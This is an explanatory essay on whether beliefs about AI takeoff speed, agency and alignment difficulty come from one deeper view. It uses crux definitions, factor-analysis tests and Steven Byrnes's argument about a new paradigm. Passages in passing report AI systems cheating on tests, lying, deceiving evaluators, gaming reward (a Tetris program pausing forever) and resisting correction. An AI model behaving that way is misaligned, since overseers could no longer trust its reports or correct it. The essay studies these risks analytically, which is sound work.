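# Do beliefs about AI takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty come from one underlying view?

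## The three beliefs and the claim that one view lies behind them

Many researchers expect AI systems eventually to match people at nearly all intellectual work, a stage called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They disagree about what will happen around and after that point, and how dangerous it would be. Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, whether such systems would have goals of their own, and how hard it would be to make them do what people want. People who expect an abrupt change often also expect AI to have its own goals and to be hard to control, while people who doubt one of these things tend to doubt the rest. The reason is not obvious, since the speed of technical progress and the motives of a machine seem like quite different subjects. One explanation is that all three beliefs come from a single deeper view about what advanced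 intelligence is like.

### Takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would take days to months, while a gradual one would take years or more. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, traces the idea to the early computer scientist I. J. Good. About sixty years ago, Good argued that a machine better than humans at every task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

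Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects something of this kind. In a passage that the wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* reproduces, he pictures "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few new insights to what others have published and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself. The same page gives the opposing view of the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who states his beliefs about takeoff and alignment in one sentence, a small example of how the two are bundled. He thinks people will first build systems only somewhat more powerful than humans, and that directly aligning present machine-learning techniques will be enough to make those systems safe, though he grants that they pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse).

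A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump in ability much larger than earlier trends would predict. If AI did a steadily growing share of AI research, progress could become very fast without any such jump.

Agency is the degree to which an AI system pursues its own goals across many situations rather than serving as a tool. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun has argued that future systems will be unable to deviate from the objectives and guardrails people give them. Toner contrasts them with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who expects "volition for independence" to come directly from asking AI systems to do a broad range of hard cognitive tasks, a claim that does not depend on consciousness or feelings.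 Toner also suggests a position in between, in which advanced AI would resemble a market or a bureaucracy. It would make sense to ask what such a system is optimising for, though it would be neither a mind nor something a person picks up and puts down.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers or users intend. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks it by which technique would be enough. At level 1, no special technique is necessary. At level 2, it is enough to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The middle levels require AI systems that help humans supervise other AI systems, and tools for finding signs of deception inside a model. Level 8 involves what Nate Soares of MIRI calls a "sharp left turn", where systems suddenly become so much more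 capable and strategically aware that earlier methods stop working. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

Soares belongs near the hard end. According to a contributor to Aryeh Englander's *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (2024), his reasoning is roughly that a model that generalises far beyond its training data will get physics approximately right, and contact with the world will correct its remaining errors. In this account, human values are more complicated and more accidental than physics, and nothing in the world forces a system to correct a wrong picture of them, so abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, comes close to denying that the problem is so hard. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that it "increasingly looks solvable", after reviewing the test-cheating and deception of several earlier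 models. The dispute is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for readers inside Anthropic, grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned.

The ten-level scale builds in assumptions about the other two beliefs. Levels above 3 apply only if a system understands its own situation well enough to deceive its evaluators, which implies a good deal of agency. Levels above 7 also require a sudden jump in ability. A person who answers "level 8" has therefore taken a position on takeoff as well, so some of the overlap between the beliefs may come from how people frame the question about alignment.

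### Cruxes and the single-crux hypothesis

*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as another belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would also change your mind a lot about the first. For example, someone who believes it is raining because they are standing outside and can feel the water would give up that belief if they found out they were dreaming. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* counts a proposition as a crux for a person's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI if the person gives it a probability between 5% and 95%, and if their estimate would differ by at least 5% depending on whether the proposition is true. Several propositions can also qualify jointly when none would alone. Cruxes in this sense are specific to a person, so two people who disagree may have different ones.

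The single-crux hypothesis is about a particular disagreement, namely which AI risks matter most. *Risk Areas* sorts the routes to harm into four by what drives them:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the system takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend.
- Accidents (the page has "mistakes"): the system causes harm without realising it, because the real world is complex.
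- Structural risk: harm comes out of the interaction of many parties, through incentives or culture, and no single one of them is at fault.

People rank the risks from AI differently. According to *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, seems to weight accidents, misuse and social side effects about equally, whereas Yudkowsky is much more worried about accidents, which in that list include misalignment. Under the single-crux hypothesis, differences like this come from a disagreement about alignment difficulty.

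*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* starts from the assumption that somebody will build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world. It argues that the danger from misaligned systems depends on how hard alignment is, but what a malicious person could do with an aligned system does not. So the easier alignment is, the greater the risk from misuse is relative to the risk from misalignment. For example, two people might both put the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 4%, while one thinks alignment is easy and puts the chance of a catastrophe through misalignment at 1%, and the other thinks it is hard and puts it at 30%. They would rank the two risks in opposite orders even though they agree about misuse.

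Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using scenarios. If existing techniques are largely sufficient, the main remaining risks are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. If alignment is essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and a safety-minded company should focus on proving that alignment can't be solved and raising the alarm.

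Takeoff and agency each seem to be a separate crux, which counts against the hypothesis. Suppose two engineers agree that aligning a powerful system will take about five years of trial and error. The one who expects a gradual takeoff thinks those years will be available, with systems weak enough for people to notice and repair mistakes. The one who expects takeoff within weeks thinks they won't be, and so is more worried despite having the same estimate of the technical problem. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) makes the underlying point that discontinuities reduce the opportunity to correct course. A defender could reply that alignment difficulty ought to include the time available for the work. That saves the hypothesis, but it makes takeoff part of the definition of alignment difficulty, so the hypothesis no longer explains much.

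The problem is, if anything, sharper for agency. Toner argues that if AI systems remain tools, there is little need to worry about their goals, and what matters is who uses them and for what. On that view, misuse is a bigger concern than misalignment, however hard it would be to align some other kind of machine. The definition of misalignment above even assumes a system that knows what its developer wanted and does something else, so a person who thinks of AI as a tool would call the same damage an accident. Englander likewise lists the speed of the transition and the tendency of AI systems to seek power as separate sample cruxes.

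### Three readings of the rescue

The three beliefs could still share a single crux, because takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty may look like separate cruxes only because people's views on all three follow from one deeper belief. That belief would then be the crux, and views on alignment difficulty would be just one of its consequences.

"Consequence" can mean several things here. On a statistical reading, the claim is only that answers to the three questions are correlated across people, so someone who knows one of a stranger's answers can guess the others better than chance. On a causal reading, holding one of the beliefs leads people to hold the others. On a logical reading, some premise makes all three beliefs more probable, so a reasonable person who accepts the premise should move towards accepting them, whether or not anyone has done so.

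Each of the three beliefs can be true when the others are false, and people's answers about them can be correlated without one view behind them. Suppose a pollster asks the residents of a town whether a new bridge will open late, look ugly and be noisy to cross. Half the residents read a newspaper that has predicted all three, the other half read one that has denied all three, and readers adopt each verdict separately. Their answers will be correlated, but a pollster who attributed this to distrust of the mayor would be wrong about the cause. If the mayor has no part in the work, distrusting him is also no reason to expect a late or noisy bridge.

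Now suppose that everyone in town does distrust the mayor and, for that reason alone, expects the bridge to be late, ugly and noisy. Their distrust causes all three beliefs, but it is a bad reason for them. Because everyone gives the same answers, the poll shows no correlation between the beliefs. Or suppose that the builder has run out of money, which makes all three problems more likely, but nobody knows it and residents answer at random. The lack of money would justify all three beliefs, but it has had no effect on what anyone thinks.

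The statistical reading is the least useful for tracing disagreements to their root, because it doesn't show which question to argue over. Bensinger and colleagues define a crux by what would change a person's mind, which is a causal matter. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* connects hypotheses in a large diagram whose arrows stand for "flows of evidence" rather than strict implications, so they fit the logical reading. The logical reading is trivial unless the underlying view is a different claim from the beliefs it supports. For example, the premise "AI will be sudden, wilful and hard to control" makes all three beliefs certain but explains none of them, because it only restates them.

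At least three claims could be the single view underlying these beliefs. Discontinuity is the belief that advanced AI will come from a sudden break with earlier trends and methods. Generality is the belief that one core ability underlies intelligence, and that a system with this ability can apply it to almost anything. Alienness is the belief that the motives and reasoning of advanced AI will be very different from those of humans.

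### Other questions in dispute

Takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty are only a few of the topics people argue about. Cottier and Shah's diagram has fifteen hypotheses. It puts agency and discontinuity in separate boxes, and splits discontinuity into jumps before AGI and jumps after it. Other hypotheses concern whether a collection of specialised systems would beat a single integrated one, whether present machine learning can scale up to AGI, and whether a catastrophic failure would be nearly impossible to see coming. The diagram leaves out misuse, which people also argue about.

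*List of disagreements in AI safety* covers dozens of disagreements, from what the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows about intelligence to whether AI developers can avoid a race in which each cuts corners on safety. According to the page, many of these seem to come from differences in intuition, and some may just be confusion over definitions.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* is longer still. Its questions include whether greater intelligence gives much of an advantage in practice, whether AI systems could cooperate by reading one another's source code, and how long humanity would be willing to shut down the internet to stop an escaped system. People disagree even about what counts as a "catastrophe". When Mowshowitz asked people about twenty concrete futures, they disagreed strongly over most of them. He concludes that there is "no compact central disagreement", only many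 that affect one another in complicated ways.

Some of these questions directly affect the ranking of risks but have little to do with how hard alignment is. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superhuman AI confers, whether humans or the machines themselves end up wielding it. The danger then depends largely on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nielsen thinks there probably is. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects who finds it extremely unlikely, in which neither could prove the other wrong. Two people who agree that alignment is easy could therefore still disagree about the 4% for misuse in the example above. A contributor to Englander's thread gives a similar example, in which alignment does not fail. A country without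 nuclear weapons downloads a superintelligent model and trains it to attack everyone else if the country is ever destroyed, and then somebody destroys the country.

Mowshowitz takes the length of his list as a sign that no small set of questions lies underneath. The length is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a few underlying questions can produce many others, just as one doubt about a witness can call dozens of statements into question. The wiki page mentions the possibility of collecting only the questions whose answers would determine all the others, but does not attempt it. Finding out whether the same people keep ending up on the same side would require their answers, not just a list of what people disagree about.

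## How to tell a common source from other causes of correlation

Suppose someone collected those answers and found that the three beliefs were correlated across people. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A single underlying view would produce correlations like these, but so would several other causes, some of which would produce exactly the same correlations.

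In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children's marks in different school subjects were all correlated, and he proposed that one general ability lay behind them. According to Shalizi's *Factor Models* (2016), Spearman worked out a pattern that the correlations would have to follow if he was right, found roughly that pattern in his data, and concluded that general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls this inference "logically fallacious" because quite different kinds of causes can produce the same pattern. Likewise, a single underlying view would produce this pattern in the correlations between beliefs about AI, but finding the pattern would not prove that such a view exists.

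### The one-factor model

To compare answers to different questions, researchers standardise them, which means rescaling each set so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1. Let a high score stand for a fast takeoff, strong agency or hard alignment. Spearman's model is then

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

xᵢ is a person's answer to question i and g is their position on the underlying factor, both standardised. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the answer and the factor. The term eᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as an article the person read about chip supply or a misreading of the question. The model assumes that eᵢ is unrelated to g and to the e terms for other questions.

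The correlation between two standardised answers is the average, across people, of one multiplied by the other. Multiplying out the two equations gives four terms:

average of xᵢxⱼ = λᵢλⱼ(average of g²) + λᵢ(average of geⱼ) + λⱼ(average of geᵢ) + (average of eᵢeⱼ)

The average of g² is 1 because g is standardised, and the other three averages are 0 by assumption. So the correlation is the product of the two loadings:

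rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

In an invented example, the loadings are 0.9 for takeoff, 0.8 for agency and 0.7 for alignment difficulty. The correlation between takeoff and agency is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The correlation is 0.63 between takeoff and alignment difficulty, and 0.56 between agency and alignment difficulty. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for takeoff but only 49% for alignment difficulty.

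A researcher would see only the correlations and would have to calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve takeoff and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The other two loadings cancel, so 0.81 is the square of takeoff's loading, which is therefore 0.9. The same method gives the other two loadings, 0.8 and 0.7.

### Why the test needs a fourth belief

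This perfect fit is not evidence for the model. Three beliefs give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so some set of loadings will nearly always fit. If the correlations had been 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, loadings of about 0.82, 0.61 and 0.49 would have fitted them perfectly too.

The exceptions are extreme. For example, if takeoff correlated at 0.8 with each of the other two beliefs, but those two correlated at only 0.3 with each other, takeoff's loading (its correlation with the factor) would have to be about 1.46. No correlation can exceed 1, so a single factor could not explain those answers. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* (Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, 2008) notes that factor models imply inequalities of this kind, and gives a formula for the number of exact equations that the correlations must satisfy. With one factor, that number is zero for three beliefs and two for four.

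The fourth belief could be that a catastrophic AI failure would be nearly impossible to see coming, one of the hypotheses in Cottier and Shah's diagram. Give it a loading of 0.6. Its correlations with takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty are then 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Four beliefs can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split one can multiply the correlations within the pairs:

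- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The three products agree because each is the product of all four loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, in a different order. Statisticians call this equality the tetrad constraint. If one factor of this kind explains the correlations among real answers, those correlations must satisfy the constraint, apart from sampling error.

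The way answers fail the test can help show which beliefs have something extra in common. For instance, a survey that used the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty would partly measure beliefs about takeoff. Suppose this overlap raised the correlation between takeoff and alignment difficulty from 0.63 to 0.73. The product containing that correlation would rise to 0.3504 while the other two stayed at 0.3024. This would suggest an additional link either between takeoff and alignment difficulty or between agency and foreseeability.

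The products can also indicate two sources. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), if two of the beliefs come from one source and the other two from another, only one of the three equalities between the products has to hold. For example, suppose beliefs about takeoff and agency come from one source, and beliefs about alignment difficulty and foreseeability from another, with the same loadings as before and a correlation of 0.5 between the sources. The first product is still 0.3024, but the other two fall to 0.0756.

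However, the answers still pass if the second source lies behind only one belief. If only foreseeability comes from the second source, all three of its correlations halve and all three products become 0.1512. The products are still equal despite the two sources, so their agreement does not guarantee that the fourth belief has the same source as the rest.

In a survey of 100 people, a true correlation of 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.07, so the products will never match exactly, even if the beliefs have a common source, and a small survey often can't settle whether they do. The result also depends on the choice of the fourth belief. Shalizi mentions that Spearman's equations failed when music was among the school subjects, and that Spearman then argued that musical ability did not depend on general intelligence. Spearman may have been right, but a researcher who drops any belief that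 doesn't fit can make almost any factor seem to fit the data. The researcher should therefore choose the beliefs before looking at the answers.

The arithmetic also assumes straight-line effects. That assumption would fail if moving from scepticism to mild acceptance of some deeper view barely changed people's expectations about takeoff and agency, but moving from mild to full acceptance changed them a great deal. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* that curved effects on two of the four answers are enough to make answers with a common source fail the test, and that answers without one can pass by accident. They propose a more general test that allows for curved relations. They applied it to attitudes towards four kinds of dishonest behaviour in the World Values Survey, and the results supported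 a single underlying factor, which they interpret as honesty.

### Beliefs that influence one another

Beliefs can correlate without a common source if one leads to the next. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* gives the example of depression, in which insomnia may cause fatigue, which may then trigger a loss of interest. Beliefs about AI could form a similar chain. Someone who expects takeoff within weeks might reason that only a system directing its own improvement could improve that fast, and conclude that such a system would have goals. They might then infer that a system with goals would resist correction, making alignment hard.

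In a simple chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the links. If takeoff and agency correlate at 0.72, and agency and alignment difficulty at 0.56, then takeoff and alignment difficulty correlate at 0.72 × 0.56, or about 0.40, compared with 0.63 in the earlier example of a common source. Applying the one-factor calculation to the chain gives loadings of 0.72 for takeoff, exactly 1 for agency and 0.56 for alignment difficulty. A loading of 1 means that the factor and the belief about agency are the same thing, so agency is itself the common source here and the correlations can be explained without a deeper one.

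A correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.40 would rule out this chain, but influences among the three beliefs could still explain the correlations without a common source. If takeoff also influenced alignment difficulty directly, with a strength of 0.47, and agency influenced it with a strength of only 0.22, the three correlations would be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

Imprecise questions cause a similar problem. Suppose people's real views on agency correlate at 0.9 with their answers on takeoff and at 0.7 with their answers on alignment difficulty. If the survey question about agency is so vague that answers to it correlate at only 0.8 with people's real views, the survey would again find correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher might conclude that a hidden factor explains all three beliefs, when that factor is just the belief about agency, measured badly. This is a serious risk with a word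 like "agency", which people use in many ways.

A fourth belief helps distinguish a chain from a common source if it extends the chain. If the link from alignment difficulty to foreseeability is 0.42, the first of the three products is 0.3024 and the other two are about 0.095. A chain of four beliefs therefore clearly fails the test.

Influence can run in both directions, and then the test may not help at all. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that mental abilities are correlated because they help one another to develop. Better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. They borrow their mathematics from ecology, where the populations in a lake can all do well together without any single "lake quality" that causes it. In their mutualism model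 each ability grows until it settles at a level given by

xᵢ = Kᵢ + (the sum, over the other abilities j, of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)

where Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j.

In a simulation of 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, the limits on those abilities were unrelated. Without mutual help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. When every ability helped every other with a strength (M) of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well, although the simulation contained no such factor. Some simulated people had slightly higher limits on average, and mutual help spread that advantage to all their abilities. Two people could have the same high scores for different reasons, one because of memory and the other because of language.

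Beliefs could behave in the same way. Suppose each of the three beliefs settles at a level equal to the person's own evidence on that question plus 0.2 times the sum of their other two beliefs, and the three bodies of evidence are unrelated. The correlations between the beliefs are then exactly 0.5. Adding a fourth similar belief raises them all to two-thirds, so the three products are equal and the answers pass the test. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their model with equal M is statistically equivalent to a factor model with equal loadings, so no amount of data on these correlations could separate the two. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that three models of yes-or-no answers are mathematically the same, although each explains the association between answers differently.

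### Two camps, or a thousand small considerations

Suppose instead that the respondents belong to two equally large camps, and that the three beliefs are independent within each camp. On every question, one camp's average answer is one standard deviation above the overall average and the other camp's is one standard deviation below, where the standard deviation is the spread within a camp. If that standard deviation is 1, each answer has a total variance of 2, half from the gap between the camps and half from differences within them. Only the gap makes answers to different questions vary together, so the correlation between any two beliefs is 1/2.

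Two camps can also produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 if they differ more on takeoff than on alignment difficulty. Camp membership then replaces the common factor g in the algebra, but takes only two values. Shalizi cites a general result that for any factor model, some model with one more cluster than there are factors has the same averages and correlations. A good fit to a one-factor model therefore doesn't show whether people vary by degree or fall into two camps.

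People's individual answers might show whether the correlations come from two camps. In this example, the camps overlap so much that a graph of the answers to any one question would have a single broad peak. Averaging each person's three answers cancels some of the individual variation but keeps the gap between the camps, so a graph of the averages would have two peaks if the answers within each camp follow a bell curve. Another check is to look for correlations within each camp, since there should be none if the camps alone explain the correlations. Neither check would show why the camps exist. People might have joined a camp because they shared a view of intelligence, or joined for social reasons and picked up the beliefs afterwards.

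Many independent causes can also produce correlations that look as if they come from a single source. In 1914 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that marks in different tests are correlated because each test draws on many small, unrelated abilities, and the tests overlap in which ones they use. He checked this with a deck of cards and 5,220 dice rolls. Shalizi repeated the exercise with 50 simulated people, 11 tests and a pool of 500 independent abilities. A standard statistical test gave no reason to reject the hypothesis that a single factor explained the correlations between the scores.

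Suppose there are a thousand considerations about AI, and people's opinions on each are unrelated to their opinions on the others. A random 810 of them bear on takeoff, a random 640 on agency and a random 490 on alignment difficulty. A person's answer on each topic is the sum of their opinions on the considerations that bear on it. Because the sets overlap, the answers correlate at about 0.72 for takeoff and agency, 0.63 for takeoff and alignment difficulty, and 0.56 for agency and alignment difficulty. This model fits Mowshowitz's long list of cruxes fairly well. His claim that there is no compact central disagreement could be true even if a survey found what looked like one strong factor. In that case, arguing about any single consideration would change people's answers very little.

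### From differences between people to changes of mind

All these correlations describe how people differ from one another, whereas a crux is about how one person would change their mind. A pattern that holds between people can be absent or reversed within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, people might adopt their views on takeoff, agency and alignment together when they first read about AI, then revise each view separately. Their views would be strongly correlated in a survey, but someone who later changed their mind about takeoff would keep their old views on agency and alignment.

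Asking the same people repeatedly gives better evidence of whether a correlation has a common source. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* did this for mental abilities, using data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. The study compared a common factor with mutualism, in which each ability helps the other grow, and with "investment", in which reasoning ability helps knowledge grow. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also simulated data from the rival explanations and found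 that their method would almost always have favoured a rival if it had been true. A similar study of beliefs about AI could check whether changes in one belief come before changes in another, though an outside event might still cause both.

An experiment can better tell the explanations apart, because they predict different results when someone directly changes one belief and nothing else. In the table, which uses the invented numbers from above, a person's view of takeoff has changed only because of a persuasive argument about takeoff.

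| Explanation | Four-belief test | Effect on the other two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| One common source | Passes | None |
| Chain from takeoff to agency to alignment difficulty | Fails if a fourth belief extends the chain | Agency moves 0.72 times as far as takeoff, alignment difficulty 0.40 times as far |
| Mutual reinforcement, strength 0.2 | Passes | Each moves a quarter as far as takeoff |
| Two camps | Passes | None, unless the person also changes camp |

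If a deeper view causes all three beliefs, changing one of them does not change the view, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. The other two beliefs should therefore stay the same. To show that a source causes the beliefs, a researcher has to change the source and see whether the beliefs change too.

The size of the changes also matters. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, point out that a good fit does not by itself establish what causes what. They show that any outside influence that reaches the answers only through the factor must move each answer in proportion to its loading. In the invented example, an argument that shifted the source by half a standard deviation would have to shift takeoff by 0.45, agency by 0.40 and alignment difficulty by 0.35. If takeoff moved and agency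 did not, the argument could not be acting only through the source.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried a version of this test on a life satisfaction questionnaire. If one underlying satisfaction explained both the answers and their link with mortality, the difference in answers to each question between people who later died and people who survived should have been proportional to that question's loading. The data gave strong evidence that the differences were not proportional. This requirement is very demanding for beliefs about AI, since an article about chip supply could reasonably change someone's view of takeoff without changing their views of agency or alignment difficulty. A common source could strongly influence all three beliefs without being the only influence on any of them.

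A practical experiment would give a random half of a group an argument for one proposed source, such as the view that advanced AI will come from a sudden break with earlier methods. The argument would not mention goals or alignment. The other half would read something unrelated, and everyone would answer questions about the source and the three beliefs before and after reading. If the argument changed people's views of the source and the three beliefs then shifted in roughly the expected proportions, that would be good evidence that the source helps cause the beliefs. It would not be conclusive, because an alarming argument might also affect people's mood, which might in turn change their beliefs.

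## Discontinuity as the source: will advanced AI come from a sudden break?

People were arguing about a sudden break in AI progress long before today's chatbots, mostly about its speed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. He called it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this "slow" takeoff would require the world economy to grow by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

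Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, which will already transform the economy and military power. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists. Yudkowsky pictures a small team in a basement building AGI before any weaker system has had these effects.

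In November 2021, MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's live responses to Christiano's essay, followed by a conversation between the two. They also disagreed about the past. In a later conversation, Christiano suspected Yudkowsky of overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, had been. But their disagreement was one of degree, since Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

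Doubling times don't imply that AI will have goals or be hard to align. Deriving all three beliefs from a sudden break requires a fuller account of what comes after the break, and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has written one.

### From a new paradigm to a fast takeoff

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, traces his disagreement with most other safety researchers to a single belief. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are on a smooth path to superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach that level. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a fundamentally different way of building and training AI that uses the same learning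 tricks as the human brain.

He admits he could be wrong that LLMs will fall short, and he doesn't argue for it in the post. He does argue that a more powerful method exists. In his view, the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how it works. That one design implies some core of general intelligence, and people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. The brain is good evidence that important learning methods remain undiscovered, but much weaker evidence that someone will discover them before LLMs, or systems descended from them, reach superintelligence.

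A new paradigm could arrive and then improve slowly, so Byrnes needs further premises to conclude that takeoff will be fast. One is that the paradigm will require very little computing power. He guesses that a researcher could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that went into training LLMs in 2022. Another is that little research will remain once the paradigm does anything impressive. He estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. By his account, it takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario based on LLMs.

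Byrnes expects so little research because he thinks brain-like systems learn differently from LLMs. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but imitation is limited to what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its own abilities, as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, did by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. Byrnes also expects that training a system up to adult human level will take only a couple of weeks. He estimates that zero to two years will pass between the new paradigm looking irrelevant and superintelligence arriving, and that takeoff will fill only part of that time.

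Byrnes compares his route with others using a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In LLM-based scenarios such as *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but effort rises faster because AI systems do a growing share of the research. If recalcitrance doubled while effort grew tenfold, progress would be five times as fast. In Byrnes's scenario, the same speedup could happen with no extra effort if the new paradigm cut recalcitrance to a fifth.

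Reaching advanced AI through LLMs does not require a sudden break. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. So someone who expects a rapid takeoff does not necessarily expect a break.

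### From a new paradigm to goals and hard alignment

The argument so far doesn't show that advanced AI will be an agent, since a sudden break could instead produce a machine that is superb at answering questions but has no aims of its own. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues for agency using a further premise about where an AI system's abilities come from.

Byrnes thinks that when an LLM produces something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a human would write something similar in that situation. He gives made-up chances of an LLM proving a difficult theorem. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict human text, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a reward) on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes credits imitation because learning from human text raises the chance by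 a factor of 10⁴⁷, while all later training raises it by a factor of 300. The later training still turns a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does.

A brain-like system would learn all its behaviour from reward and none from imitation. It would take an action because the action was part of a plan it wanted to carry out. This agency would come from the system's design rather than from the break itself, since a break could equally lead to a paradigm with less reinforcement learning.

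Byrnes argues that the same design makes alignment hard. He gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn how to get ice cream, but would feel no pull to fit in with the people queuing. A brain-like system could likewise learn about human kindness in order to deal with people, without becoming kind, whereas an LLM picks up kind behaviour by imitation. The brain-like system's motives would come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows what that code should be. Reward functions can lead to unintended behaviour, as when a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Penalising bad behaviour doesn't easily fix this, because a system that misbehaves without getting caught earns the same reward as one that behaves well.

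The system would also keep learning as it worked, so it could start with good intentions and lose them. Weaker AI systems would struggle to supervise it. If the system had spent six months building a company, a supervisor would have to learn most of what it had learned to judge one of its decisions.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes part of this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks training on human feedback, tools for inspecting models' internals and methods for controlling untrusted AI would carry over to a paradigm based on reinforcement learning. He agrees that two paradigms can have very different implications for alignment, but adds that this can be true even if progress between them is continuous.

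AI research has already been through one change of this kind, when researchers shifted their attention from game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning to LLMs. If Byrnes is right about imitation, that change made alignment easier, and the one he expects would make it harder again. A break could therefore make alignment easier or harder, depending on the new paradigm.

Byrnes doesn't think that staying with LLMs would avoid the danger either. If LLMs did reach AGI, he expects it would be because developers had let reinforcement learning determine far more of their behaviour and had let them learn continuously, which would remove the reasons today's models behave well. He mentions reports that "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. So even on his account, agency and alignment difficulty depend on how much of a system's behaviour comes from reward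 rather than imitation, and gradual progress could shift that balance too. Reliance on reward is therefore a more plausible source of beliefs about both than discontinuity is, but it does not by itself lead to a fast takeoff.

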